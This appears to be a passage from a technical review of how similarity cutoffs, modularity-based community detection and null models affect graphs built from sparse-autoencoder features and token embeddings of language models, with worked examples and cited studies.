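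Raising γ lowers the limit to √(2m/γ). At mean degree 10, γ must exceed about 89 to keep the weekday clique separate from its twin. But the same graph might also contain a broad group of 500 features, each with ten random edges inside the group and none outside. Once γ exceeds about 33, cutting that group into two random halves raises the score, so no single γ suits both groups. Good and colleagues add that it is unclear how to choose the right value without already knowing what a true group looks like.

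### High modularity without clusters

Researchers often take a modularity above 0.3 or 0.4 as a sign of real groups, a rule of thumb that Fortunato and Barthélemy repeat. Random graphs can also exceed these values. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004) consider a random graph with 200 nodes and a mean degree of 4. A typical division into seven equal groups has about 8 edges inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that typically at least one has about 36 edges inside each group, which gives a modularity of about 0.49.

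Mathematicians have since put bounds on this effect. For a large random graph with a fixed mean degree c above 1, McDiarmid and Skerman report that the highest modularity is almost certainly between 0.668/√c and 3.06/√c. An estimate from physics is about 0.97/√c.

| Mean degree | Proved minimum | Physics estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

When a random graph has a mean degree of 1 or less, its modularity approaches 1 as the graph grows, because the graph splits into small components. An analyst who picks the cutoff with the highest modularity may therefore just be picking the sparsest graph. In the denser graph that keeps the top 1% of pairs, independent random edges give a modularity of at most about 0.24, so they could not explain a score of 0.3.

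But edges between similar features are not independent, and geometry alone can produce a high score. Suppose 100 features cover a circle evenly and each has an edge to its two neighbours. Cutting the circle into ten arcs of ten features gives a modularity of 0.80. Shifting all the cuts by one feature gives the same score, so the borders between the arcs are arbitrary even though the circle is real. McDiarmid and Skerman also list a result that the best modularity approaches 1 for random geometric graphs, which connect randomly placed points that lie close together. This matters most if the features lie near a low-dimensional surface.

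The comparison must therefore use random graphs and repeat the search for the best division on each one. Comparing the division with random divisions of the same graph is misleading, because random divisions score below zero on average and almost any optimized division looks impressive next to them.

Scores from dictionaries of different sizes are not directly comparable either. Good and colleagues show that the maximum modularity tends to rise as a graph gains more groups, even if each group is no better separated than before, so a larger dictionary could score higher for this reason alone.

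### Many different divisions with nearly the same score

Even where the true groups have the highest score, other divisions may score almost as high. Good and colleagues calculate that merging two of k equal groups lowers Q by at most 2/k². For 20 groups this is 0.005. For 814 groups, the number of communities in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, it would be about 0.000003 if they were all the same size. The number of possible mergers also grows quickly with the number of groups. If 20 groups form a chain, there are 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, ways to merge neighbours. Divisions with many mergers have a lower Q, but a great many still score close to the maximum.

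Good and colleagues sampled such high-scoring divisions of a bacterium's metabolic network, which has 482 nodes. To find out where the divisions disagreed, they kept the largest groups of each and merged the rest into one. Keeping nine groups reduced the average distance between divisions by only 0.05%, and the distance fell below half its original value only when they kept two. The divisions therefore disagreed mainly about the largest groups, which an analyst would be most likely to name and discuss.

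Rerunning the algorithm with different random seeds shows some of this variation, but perhaps not all. In the same network, the average density of the groups varied less than half as much across Louvain runs as across runs of a slower search method. Louvain tends to find similar solutions, so agreement between its runs can make the graph seem to determine the groups more strongly than it does.

In *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG*, Hossain and Sarıyüce (2026) study Leiden on graphs of entities and relationships that language models extract from documents. They state a theorem that sparse graphs with n nodes have exponentially many divisions within a margin of order 1/n of the best modularity score, but their proof only supports a margin that doesn't shrink with n. At mean degree 2 this margin is above 1, which covers most of modularity's possible range, so the argument by Good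 and colleagues is firmer. Hossain and Sarıyüce's experiment is more informative. Over ten Leiden runs on a graph from podcast transcripts, the largest cluster ranged from 780 to 1,069 nodes. The runs agreed well overall, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.94, where 1 means identical divisions and 0 means chance agreement. An analyst could therefore trust most of these assignments, but not the exact extent of the largest cluster.

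### When the graph no longer contains the groups

The problems so far come from modularity. Another limit applies to every method, because a graph may contain too little information about its groups. Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011) locate this point in *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks*. They use the stochastic block model, a random graph with planted groups in which edges are more likely inside groups than between them. For groups of equal size, let a be the average number of edges from a node to its own group, b the average number to any one other group, and c the mean degree. Their condition for finding the groups is then

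a − b > √c

With two groups and a mean degree of 10, an algorithm can recover the groups better than chance only if a feature's average number of edges to its own group exceeds its average number to the other by more than 3.2. Seven edges to its own group and three to the other are enough. Six and four are not, although 60% of the edges then lie inside the groups. For two groups, mathematicians have proved that below this threshold no test can reliably tell the graph from a random one without groups.

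The statement needs some qualification when there are more than four groups. Decelle and colleagues found a narrow range below the threshold where the groups are detectable in principle, but probably not by any fast algorithm. When the number of groups exceeds about √n, the threshold itself changes, and fast recovery is possible even below the classical one. Chin, Mossel and colleagues (2025) proposed the new threshold in *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound*, and Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen (2025) completed the evidence for it in *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities (II)*. A dictionary of 16,384 features in families of 20 would have about 819 groups, well above √n = 128, so the classical condition may be too pessimistic for it.

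Detectability and the resolution limit are different obstacles. In a 20-feature clique at mean degree 10, each feature has 19 edges to its own group and almost none to any other, so a − b is far above √10 ≈ 3.2. The graph therefore contains more than enough information to detect the clique, but maximizing modularity can merge it with a neighbouring group. A method without a resolution limit could keep the two separate.

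If groups fall below the detectability threshold, no method can recover them from the graph, but a different cutoff or a weighted graph might preserve enough of the original similarities to reveal them. The block model also assumes that edges are independent, whereas similar features form extra triangles, which may carry additional information.

### Where modularity works well

Modularity can recover large, well-separated groups, even at cutoffs where connected components fail. In the previous section, about 13 or 14 edges joined the two planted groups of 100 features into one component at a cutoff of 0.35. But each group has a total degree of about 6,800, far above the limit of 117, and random rewiring would put about 3,400 edges between them. Merging the groups would therefore lower Q from about 0.50 to 0. Even at a cutoff of 0.20, with about 670 edges between the groups, Q for the planted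 division is still about 0.43.

A high cutoff causes the opposite error. At 0.60, each feature has only about two edges in its group, so each group resembles a sparse random graph. Dividing a group further raises the score, so an algorithm would return more than two communities.

Theorems support the favorable case. McDiarmid and Skerman report that for a fixed number of equally large planted groups, the optimal division agrees with the planted one on nearly all nodes as the mean degree grows. If the mean degree grows faster than ln n, the two almost certainly match exactly. Chen and Hero (2014), in *Universal Phase Transition in Community Detectability under a Stochastic Block Model*, report that an eigenvector-based version of modularity maximization succeeds for two large groups, whatever the ratio of their sizes, as long as the edge probability between the groups is below √(p₁p₂), where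 p₁ and p₂ are the edge probabilities within them.

Good and colleagues likewise expect modularity to perform well on fairly small networks with a few groups that neither overlap nor contain subgroups. A graph of a few hundred features from two or three distant topics might meet these conditions, but a full dictionary probably doesn't, because feature splitting produces groups within groups and some features belong to several topics.

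Large groups can also be merged if their densities differ greatly. McDiarmid and Skerman describe three equally large groups with edge probabilities of 0.06, 0.12 and 0.66 within groups and at most 0.04 between groups. The true division scores 0.30, but merging the two sparser groups raises the score to 0.34. The densest group accounts for most of the edges in the graph, which lowers the number expected between the other two. A large block of near-duplicate features could have the same effect on the rest of a dictionary.

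## Simulations: what thresholding does to data without clusters

The random graph is a weak baseline for similarity data because it treats edges as independent. Each feature appears in thousands of pairs, and a generic feature may score highly in many of them. Simulations that include this dependence show which properties of a thresholded graph can appear when the data contain no groups.

### Normally distributed scores

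Cantwell and colleagues give every pair of nodes i and j a score Xᵢⱼ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Scores that share a node, such as Xᵢⱼ and Xᵢₖ, have correlation ρ, and scores with no node in common are uncorrelated. A pair gets an edge if its score is at least the threshold t. All nodes are statistically identical, so the model has no groups.

To sample from the model, draw an independent standard normal value Zᵢ for each node and Yᵢⱼ for each pair, and compute

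Xᵢⱼ = √(1 − 2ρ) · Yᵢⱼ + √ρ · (Zᵢ + Zⱼ)

Zᵢ is node i's general tendency to have high scores, and Yᵢⱼ is noise specific to the pair. Two scores that share node i have only the term √ρ · Zᵢ in common, so their correlation is ρ, which ranges from 0 to 1/2. At 0 the result is an ordinary random graph, and at 1/2 the Z values alone determine every edge.

For any ρ, the cutoff determines the mean degree in the same way as for random directions, so ρ only changes how the edges are distributed. For example, 16,384 nodes have a mean degree of 2 at a cutoff of 3.67. With ρ = 0.25, a node with an average Z has about 0.2 edges, while a node with Z = 3 has about 100. About 22 nodes have a Z of 3 or more. In a feature dictionary, these highly connected nodes might be punctuation features.

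The model also covers scores that aren't normal, such as skewed ones, provided that applying the same increasing function to every score makes them jointly normal. Applying that function to both the scores and the cutoff leaves the graph unchanged.

Thresholding these scores produces several properties that researchers associate with complex networks:

- **Heavy-tailed degrees.** A few nodes have far more edges than the rest. With 100,000 nodes, a mean degree of 100 and a large ρ, an analyst could easily mistake the degree distribution for a power law. The sum of a node's scores is still normally distributed, so the heavy tail needs both correlation and thresholding.
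- **Many triangles.** Each node belongs to more triangles than in a random graph, by multiple orders of magnitude.
- **Short paths.** In simulations with 100 to 30,000 nodes and a mean degree of 5, the average path length grew more slowly than the logarithm of n.
- **A large component.** It appears at a mean degree of 1 or less. At ρ = 1/2, every node with an edge also has an edge to the node with the highest Z, so the graph is one component plus isolated nodes.

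*Universal power laws in the threshold network model* (2009) describes a related model in which each node has a random weight. When the weights follow an exponential or power-law distribution, the node degrees have a power-law tail, again without any groups.

The clustering coefficient is the probability that two neighbours of a node also have an edge to each other. Despite its name, it doesn't measure clusters in the sense used here. In Cantwell and colleagues' model, it falls towards zero as the graph grows, even when the number of triangles per node rises, because the number of pairs of neighbours around hubs grows faster than the number of triangles. When the team fitted the model to networks of school friendships, scientific co-authors and interacting proteins, it roughly matched the degrees but generally had a lower clustering coefficient than the real data.

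They also state that the model has no community structure in large graphs. This is because, in the sampling formula, a high Z raises a node's scores with all other nodes equally. But Louvain or Leiden would still return communities, as they do in an ordinary sparse random graph.

### Correlations constrain one another

Cantwell and colleagues add a caveat. Their model can produce a table of scores that no set of correlations could match, so it doesn't apply directly to thresholded correlation matrices. For example, feature k cannot have a correlation of 0.9 with both i and j if i and j have a correlation of 0. The third correlation has a lower limit:

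ρᵢⱼ ≥ ρᵢₖ · ρⱼₖ − √((1 − ρᵢₖ²)(1 − ρⱼₖ²))

If two of the correlations among three features are 0.9, the third must therefore be at least 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. After subtracting each feature's mean, the correlation between two features is the cosine of the angle between their lists of activation strengths. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 25.8°, so if i and j are each at that angle from the third feature, they can be at most 51.7° apart, and the cosine of 51.7° is 0.62. The same limit applies to cosines between decoder directions.

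The guarantee holds only for strong correlations. According to *When is correlation transitive*, two correlations of equal size must exceed about 0.71 to force a positive third one. But the third correlation is typically higher than the guaranteed minimum. If i and j are related only through k, their expected correlation is the product of their correlations with k, which is 0.25 when both are 0.5. Novelli and Lizier (2021), in *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, cite work in which correlations between neighbours were much higher than the minimum.

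A cutoff can turn such indirect correlations into edges, and more data won't remove those edges. *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems* (2012) reports that randomly coupled linear processes produce correlation networks with high clustering and short paths even without sampling error. Novelli and Lizier simulated similar processes on networks they had built, and the networks they inferred from pairwise dependence had too many triangles. When the true network had five groups of 20 nodes, false edges between the groups often lowered the modularity of the correct division. Indirect correlations can therefore hide real groups as well as suggest false ones.

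### Triangles in correlations of independent data

Masuda and colleagues report in their review that even completely independent data give a high clustering coefficient after thresholding. Correlations measured on a finite sample are never exactly zero, and these chance correlations constrain one another too. If k happens to correlate with both i and j, the activations of i and j both resemble k's, and therefore slightly resemble each other.

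The geometry is the same as for random directions, with the number of samples in place of the number of dimensions. With T samples, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 1/√T. The table shows the approximate effect for independent, normally distributed features when the graph keeps the 1% of pairs with the highest correlations.

| Samples | Correlation cutoff | Chance that two neighbours share an edge |
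|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.074 | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 1.2% |
| Random graph | – | 1% |

Bialonski, Wendler and Lehnertz (2011) show the same pattern with simulations in *Unraveling Spurious Properties of Interaction Networks with Tailored Random Networks*. They correlated independent series of random numbers and found far more clustering in the resulting graphs than in random graphs with the same number of edges. The excess was largest for short series and sparse graphs, and at a fixed share of edges it vanishes as the series get longer.

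Smoothing each series with a moving average made the excess larger, because neighbouring values then share much of their information. A moving average over 30 tokens increases the variance of chance correlations about 20 times, so they vary as much over 10,000 tokens as they would over about 500 independent ones. Features that stay active throughout a passage would have a similar effect.

Even a small excess can be detectable. *Sandwiching Random Geometric Graphs and Erdos-Renyi with Applications* (2024) states that a simple triangle count is enough to detect the geometry when the dimension is far below the cube of the mean degree. Keeping the top 1% of pairs among 16,384 features gives a mean degree of 164, whose cube is about 4.4 million. At that density, random directions in 2,304 dimensions should produce a statistically significant excess of triangles, so such an excess is not evidence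 of groups.

### Six null models

A useful null model therefore has to keep the properties that could produce the result without real clusters. The table lists six null models, starting with those that keep the least. Each one rules out a particular mistaken inference.

| Null model | What it keeps | Mistaken inference it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | number of edges | any large component or high modularity shows structure | hubs, transitivity |
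| Configuration model | degree of each feature | a result that hubs can explain shows structure | transitivity |
| Shuffled activations | firing rate of each feature | chance coincidences show a relationship | shared topics, long runs of activity |
| Block shuffles | firing within documents | shared topics or long runs show a closer relationship | grammar, tokenization, what the model learned |
| Gaussian vectors | mean and covariance of the directions | an unevenly spread dictionary contains clusters | near-duplicates, effects of the text or the SAE |
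| Untrained network | architecture, text and SAE training method | a stable group must come from the model's training | whether the trained model uses the group |

The null models randomize different things, so the list isn't strictly cumulative. Random graphs and the configuration model randomize the finished graph. Shuffles randomize the activations, so they suit measures of co-firing, while Gaussian vectors suit decoder cosines.

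#### Why the configuration model fails for correlations

The configuration model, which modularity also uses as its reference, randomly rewires a graph's edges while preserving each node's degree. It is a sensible baseline when the edges could have formed independently, as in a friendship network.

Correlations cannot form independently of one another, so even pure noise has some transitivity, which the configuration model removes. In the example with 100 samples, the model would predict that about 1% of pairs of a feature's neighbours share an edge, compared with 4% in the independent data. An analyst would see a fourfold excess that hubs don't explain and might conclude that unrelated features form groups. Masuda and colleagues consider the configuration model inappropriate for correlation networks for this reason. They add that it performed worse than a simpler null that treats all nodes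 alike in benchmark tests with groups of different sizes.

Shuffling the entries of a similarity matrix has the same weakness. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which studies the vision model DINO, uses a shuffled matrix as a baseline for how often pairs of concepts are active together. Shuffling keeps the distribution of co-activation strengths, and the paper treats a substantial deviation from the baseline as a sign of meaningful organization. But a few very common concepts could also cause such a deviation, because shuffling spreads their high values over the whole matrix.

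A better option is to generate a random matrix that real data could produce. The Hirschberger–Qi–Steuer (HQS) algorithm gives each node a list of random numbers and computes the covariances between the lists. It sets the list length so that the covariances have the same mean and variance as in the real data. For cosines with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, each list has 100 numbers, which equals the effective dimension from the theory of random directions. *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters* compares HQS networks with degree-preserving ones and notes that only the HQS networks are designed to keep the transitive structure.

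HQS treats all nodes alike, so it doesn't reproduce hubs. *Constructing networks by filtering correlation matrices* (Kojaku and Masuda, 2019) uses a configuration model for correlations, which keeps each node's variance and its total correlation with the other nodes. This model is one of the baselines for Scola, the paper's method for choosing edges.

#### Shuffling the activations

A feature-wise shuffle moves each feature's activation strengths to random tokens, independently of the other features. This preserves each feature's firing rate but removes any relationship between features. The analyst then recomputes the similarities, so the null includes both chance correlations and their transitivity. *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* repeats the graph construction on 30 random samples of the data and runs a matched shuffle for each.

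Keeping each feature's firing rate in the shuffle matters most for rare features. Suppose that 16,384 unrelated features each fire on 10 of 10,000 tokens. Any two of them have about a 1% chance of sharing at least one token, and a single shared token gives a phi of 0.10. That is ten times the standard deviation of chance correlations in a sample of this size, so a normal approximation would put its probability near zero. Yet at a cutoff of 0.09, each feature would have about 160 edges by chance, and a shuffle that keeps firing rates would produce about as many.

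A feature-wise shuffle doesn't reproduce the effect of shared topics. Suppose that 1% of the documents in a very large corpus are about chess, and that two features each fire on 10% of the tokens in those documents and nowhere else. Even if they fire independently of each other within the chess documents, their phi over the whole corpus is about 0.10, compared with nearly 0 after the shuffle. An edge between them shows that both features belong to chess texts, but not that they have any closer connection.

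Block shuffles come in two versions, which test different things. One shuffles each feature's activations only within each document. This preserves how often the feature fires in each document, so the chess features would still have a phi of about 0.10, and their edge would no longer look surprising. Any correlation above this null means that the features fire on the same tokens more often than sharing documents would predict, which grammar or tokenization could still explain.

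The other version shuffles whole blocks of text, such as documents of equal length, separately for each feature. Features then no longer share topics, but each keeps its long runs of activity. This corrects a weakness of the feature-wise shuffle, which breaks up the runs and therefore underestimates how large chance correlations can be. Masuda and colleagues describe a similar method for time series, which joins the ends of each series into a ring and rotates each ring by a random amount.

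#### Random directions with the same spread

For decoder cosines, the analyst can draw random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean μ and covariance matrix Σ as the real directions:

x = μ + Σ^(1/2) · u

where u is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The null keeps any common offset and any axes along which the dictionary spreads most. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, uses it for token embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to the tokens in its vocabulary, and finds that it reproduces their heavy-tailed degrees but not their fragmentation.

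Two common alternatives preserve less of the data's structure. Hu also permutes each coordinate separately across the tokens, which preserves the distribution of each coordinate but not the correlations between coordinates. Li and colleagues compare SAE features with random directions of unit length, which preserve only the number of features and dimensions. Beating this baseline shows that the directions aren't uniformly random, but unevenly spread directions would beat it even without clusters.

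The Gaussian null can be too strict for large clusters. A group that contains much of the dictionary helps determine the covariance, so the random vectors partly reproduce the group's high cosines. This hardly matters for small families. Seven weekday features among 16,384 account for about 0.04% of the total squared length, no more than an average axis in 2,304 dimensions.

#### Untrained networks

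For this null, researchers run the same text through a network with the same architecture but random weights, train a new SAE on its activations and repeat the clustering. A random network still assigns each token its own activations, so groups that reflect the tokenizer or word frequency can survive. This comparison is important because Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on random transformers can have interpretable features.

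If the same group appears in the untrained network, training isn't necessary to produce it. The trained model may still use the group, but only an intervention could show that. If the untrained network lacks the group, training is a likely cause of the group, but the SAE may also have fitted the random activations less well. Comparing the two SAEs' reconstruction errors would help distinguish these explanations.

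### Same cutoff or same number of edges

An analyst can apply the same cutoff to the real data and the null, or adjust the null's cutoff until both graphs have the same number of edges. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose a dictionary of 16,384 features has a mean degree of 2 at a cosine cutoff of 0.40, and its largest component contains 20% of the features. The null consists of 16,384 random vectors with an effective dimension of 100.

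| Comparison | Null's cutoff | Null's mean degree | Null's largest component | Real graph appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cutoff | 0.40 | 0.3 | under 1% | unusually connected |
| Same number of edges | 0.357 | 2 | 80% | unusually fragmented |

Both descriptions are correct. The real dictionary has about seven times as many pairs with a cosine above 0.40 as the null, so its largest component is bigger at the same cutoff. Its edges are also concentrated in separate parts of the graph, which is visible only when the null has the same number of edges.

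The same cutoff is therefore appropriate for testing whether similarities this high would occur by chance, for example within a small family. But it can make a difference in the number of edges look like a difference in their arrangement. Masuda and colleagues describe this problem in brain imaging, where patients' networks may look less organized than healthy people's only because they have fewer edges.

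Giving both graphs the same number of edges is better for comparing components, modularity or clustering coefficients, because all of these depend strongly on the mean degree, but the null graph may then have to include very weak pairs. With a million independent tokens, for instance, the top 1% of shuffled correlations would start at around 0.002, while the top 1% in the real data might start at 0.05. The comparison would then test how the edges are arranged, but not how much stronger the real correlations are.

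Plotting the largest component against the mean degree instead of the cutoff, as Hu does, makes the second comparison at every density at once.

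## Threshold sweeps on language models

### Token embeddings in six models

Hu ran this comparison on the token embeddings of six open language models with 7 to 21 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and gpt-oss-20B. Each graph has one node for every token in the model's vocabulary, or about 128,000 to 201,000 nodes. An edge connects two tokens when the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds the cutoff. Hu swept the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

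The models' token graphs break up at very different cutoffs. In gpt-oss-20B, over 99% of the tokens stay in one component up to a cutoff of about 0.4. A graph of the same number of random vectors, spread evenly in 2,880 dimensions, would have a mean degree of 1 at a cutoff near 0.08, so the embeddings of gpt-oss-20B probably share a common offset or vary mostly along a few axes. The Llama and Qwen models have much lower similarities, and their large components break up at lower cutoffs.

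Hu used the cutoff at which the mean degree is 1 as a reference point. The largest component there contains 0.6% to 5% of the vocabulary, which is in line with the roughly 2% expected in a random graph of this size. The token graphs differ from random graphs at lower cutoffs. A random graph has half of its nodes in one component at a mean degree of 1.4, but the token graphs reach that point only at a mean degree between 6 and 11.

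For the rest of the study, Hu used one working cutoff per model, 0.015 to 0.052 below the reference point. This small reduction raises the mean degree to between 1.4 and 2.6. The table gives the share of tokens in the largest component at the working cutoff. The nulls, which are the covariance-matched Gaussian vectors and the permuted coordinates from the previous section, have the same number of edges. The random-graph row comes from the equation for the giant component.

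| | All tokens | Tokens containing a letter | Spelling variants merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained embeddings | 2–13% | 1.9–8.7% | 2.9–11.9% |
| Gaussian null | 17–55% | 11–35% | 22–63% |
| Permuted null | 36–83% | – | – |
| Random graph | 51–90% | – | – |

The trained embeddings and the nulls have a similar share of tokens with at least one neighbour, but the trained tokens are linked in many small groups. Hubs can't explain this, because they normally make a giant component appear sooner and the Gaussian null has a comparable number of them.

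Between 34% and 45% of the small groups consist only of variants of one string that differ in capitalization or surrounding spaces, which the tokenizer lists as separate tokens. Hu merged these variants and the fragmentation remained, as the last column shows. The study doesn't determine what the other groups encode, but it shows that the covariance of the embeddings is not enough to produce them.

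Individual edges look less important in light of an intervention by Hu, who rotated every embedding in Qwen3 8B by about 8°, either in a random direction or away from its neighbors in the graph. The random rotation removed 9% of the edges and the targeted one removed 92%. Two neighbors that each turn 8° can end up 16° further apart, enough to lower a cosine from 0.30 to 0.02. Yet on two prompts, the texts generated after the two edits were indistinguishable in repetition and several other statistics. With only two prompts and such coarse measures, this is weak evidence about the model, but it shows how easily a thresholded graph can change without a change in the measured behavior.

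Hu also compared the models by three statistics of their largest components: mean degree, modularity, and the number of communities divided by the number of tokens. Models of the same family had similar values. This comparison uses only the working cutoffs, which lie at different distances from the reference point. All three statistics depend on graph density, so some of the differences between families may come from the position of the cutoff. Hu leaves open how the cutoff affects these properties.

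These results for token embeddings may not hold for SAE features. The tokenizer fixes the set of tokens before training, including near-duplicates, whereas an SAE learns its own dictionary. Its sparsity penalty discourages redundant features, but feature splitting creates families of similar ones, so a feature graph could be more or less fragmented than a token graph. Many studies of SAE features also measure co-firing, which has no counterpart in a table of embeddings. An analyst can still draw the same curves for a set of decoder directions.

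### Features linked across layers

In 2024, Balcells and colleagues built one of the earlier large graphs of SAE features. They used GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features in each of 12 layers, and compared features only between adjacent layers, which gave more than six billion pairs. They scored these pairs on 10 million tokens of text.

They used two very different cutoffs. One is a Pearson correlation of 0.95, used to determine whether a feature "passes through" to the next layer. A person set it by judging whether the written descriptions of random pairs of features matched. The search started at 0.5 and halved the remaining range after each judgement. This is efficient if every pair above some correlation matches and every pair below it doesn't, but a single wrong judgement can confine the search to the wrong half of the range. Some descriptions were wrong even for pairs with a correlation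 of 0.99, such as two features that both respond to the word "pad". Such an error makes a matching pair look different and pushes the cutoff up.

At a cutoff of 0.95, more than half of the features in each layer appear to be new or to vanish before the next layer, and in later layers the share reaches 80%. A lower cutoff would reclassify some of these as passing through. The team varied the cutoff but reported the number of strong neighbours per feature rather than the resulting clusters. Almost no feature has a neighbour at a cutoff of 1, and a substantial number of features have more than ten neighbours only when the cutoff is 0.2 or lower. Most features therefore have few neighbours across a wide range of cutoffs, and 0.95 and 0.1 lie near the ends of that range.

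They used a cutoff of 0.1 with each similarity measure to find communities, but a value of 0.1 is not equivalent across measures. In the team's random samples, a pair with a Jaccard similarity of 0.12 consisted of a feature for crime and violence and one for criminal charges. A pair with a Pearson correlation of 0.10 combined terms about laws with words of general commentary. These are single examples, but they suggest that the Pearson graph includes more unrelated pairs, which may be why "Allen" and "Adams" ended up in the same community.

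In the communities the team displays, features from the same layer had a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.75, although the team hadn't used it to form the communities. This makes it unlikely that the co-firing cutoff alone created them. However, the check covers only a few chosen examples, and the community-detection algorithms don't account for layers. Modularity compares the graph with a baseline that includes some edges between features in the same layer, but this graph can't have any.

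They also tested whether the edges reflect causal effects. For each measure, they sorted pairs into ten ranges of similarity and sampled ten pairs per range from each of the 11 pairs of layers. They then set the earlier feature to zero, kept the SAE's reconstruction error fixed, and recorded how much the later feature changed. The average effect rose with similarity for every measure, most weakly for Jaccard. They describe the link between Pearson correlation and causal effect as weak. Ablating one feature at a time can miss a real cause, because a second feature may keep the later one active. The test also applies only to edges, and a community could contain many causal edges and still have arbitrary borders.

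Later work has tested many more links. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for triples in which a feature present before a layer and a feature written by the layer's feed-forward part jointly predict a feature after the layer. They switched off the written feature and measured the change in the later feature in standard deviations. The earlier ablations lacked this scaling, which keeps features with large activations from dominating the results.

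In Pythia-160M, a small open model, 14.5% of 262,735 candidate triples had a strong effect, meaning at least two standard deviations. Among triples in which the written feature and the target had a cosine of 0.7 or more, 70% had a strong effect. A high cosine is therefore a good sign of a causal link, but a cosine cutoff misses most such links. Of the 38,125 strong triples, 88% had neither feature above 0.7 with the target, and 62% had neither above 0.4. In Gemma 3 4B, where only the 30,000 top-ranked candidates were tested, the figures were 54% and 19%. The share of links a cosine cutoff misses seems to vary between models, and perhaps with the SAEs and the selection of candidates.

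### The same score for different clusters

A sweep can also give false reassurance. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* examines 2,048 features from one layer of GPT-2 small. For each feature, it builds a small graph whose nodes are the tokens that often occur near the feature's strong activations. It then scores how similar these graphs are and uses k-means, an algorithm that returns a requested number of groups, to divide the features into ten clusters.

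To judge the clusters, the paper labels each feature as symbolic, alphabetic, numeric or mixed, according to the characters in its top tokens. Purity is the share of features whose label matches the most common label in their cluster:

P = (1/N) · Σ_c max_y n(c, y)

where N is the number of features and n(c, y) counts the features with label y in cluster c.

The paper varied how often a feature must fire to be included, and purity stayed between 0.755 and 0.757 across five settings. This is weak evidence of stability because the sweep hardly changed the data. The strictest setting dropped only 35 of the 2,048 features. Two others were meant to admit more features but could not, because the analysis only used features from the original set. A check on Python code has a similar problem. Its clustering had an adjusted Rand index of 0.94 with the main clustering, but the check reused the original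 similarity scores and left out only 18 features.

Giving each edge in the token graphs a direction had a much larger effect. The adjusted Rand index between the new and original clusterings was only 0.12, and the one cluster dominated by alphabetic features disappeared. Purity was 0.754.

| Clustering | Purity | Alphabetic cluster | Adjusted Rand index with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.757 | yes | 1 |
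| Directed edges | 0.754 | no | 0.123 |
| Edges removed | 0.754 | no | 0.088 |
| Decoder cosine | 0.754 | no | 0.002 |

The score of 0.754 recurs because about 75.4% of the features are symbolic. The formula can't give less than this share, because the most common label in any cluster is at least as frequent as "symbolic". Putting all 2,048 features in one cluster would also score 0.754. The default clustering scores 0.003 higher, a difference of about six features, and a clustering that agrees with the default no better than chance scores nearly the same.

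The minimum purity can also change. Purity ranged from 0.655 to 0.812 across 12 combinations of token-graph settings, including the default. A value of 0.655 is possible only if fewer features count as symbolic, which can happen because the labels depend on some of the same settings. The paper doesn't report how well the partitions from these combinations agree, so the range doesn't establish whether the clusters are stable.

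A single score can hide changes in cluster membership because it reduces the assignment of thousands of features to one number. Many different partitions can have almost the same modularity, for example. A sweep should therefore also report the adjusted Rand index between partitions at neighbouring cutoffs, and whether groups of interest keep their members.

### Cutoffs that act before the graph exists

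For measures of co-firing, the analyst must decide how strongly a feature has to activate to count as "on". This choice can change an edge as much as the similarity cutoff does, and a sweep over the similarity cutoff alone doesn't show its effect. Suppose two features each have some activation on 1,000 tokens and share 400 of them. Their Jaccard similarity is 400/1,600 = 0.25. If only the 200 strongest tokens for each feature count and the features share 20 of these, the similarity falls to 20/380 ≈ 0.05, and a graph with a cutoff of 0.1 no longer connects them. If they share 100, the similarity rises to 100/300 ≈ 0.33.

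The simplest rule uses one activation level for the whole SAE. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses the median of all positive activations, so features that generally activate weakly will seldom count as on. Balcells and colleagues avoid this by requiring 20% of each feature's own maximum. But a maximum depends on a single token and can only rise as the analyst adds text, so one extreme activation could make a feature look rare. Winnicki and colleagues calibrate a level for each feature from the distribution of its strongest activation in each sentence, with safeguards for rare features. This depends less on one extreme token, although the analyst must still choose where in the distribution to set the level.

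The SAE applies a cutoff even earlier. Its encoder gives every feature a score, and a selection rule sets most of the scores to zero. A ReLU SAE keeps all positive scores. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest positive scores on each token, so whether a feature fires depends on the scores of the other features. BatchTopK keeps the largest scores across a batch of tokens, so whether a feature fires also depends on which other tokens are in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) therefore calibrated a fixed cutoff for each feature on 5 million tokens before counting how often features fire together.

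*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines how close this competition can be, using five public pairs of TopK SAEs. Each pair covers one layer of a small Pythia model and the next. On Pythia-70M, the SAEs keep 16 of 32,768 features per token. Li set one active feature to zero in the earlier layer, ran the model on to the next layer, and checked which features the later SAE selected. The selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases. Lowering the feature's strength by only 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

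The reason is that many features have scores just below the cutoff. A tiny increase in score can lift a feature over the cutoff, and its strength then jumps from zero to about the cutoff value. When a feature entered or left the selection, its strength changed by a median of 5.7 to 10.1 times as much as its score. These features made up 73% to 84% of the total squared change in strengths. In a comparable pair of ReLU SAEs, at least one feature crossed zero in 69% of cases, but such features contributed only 5% of the change because their strengths grow gradually from zero.

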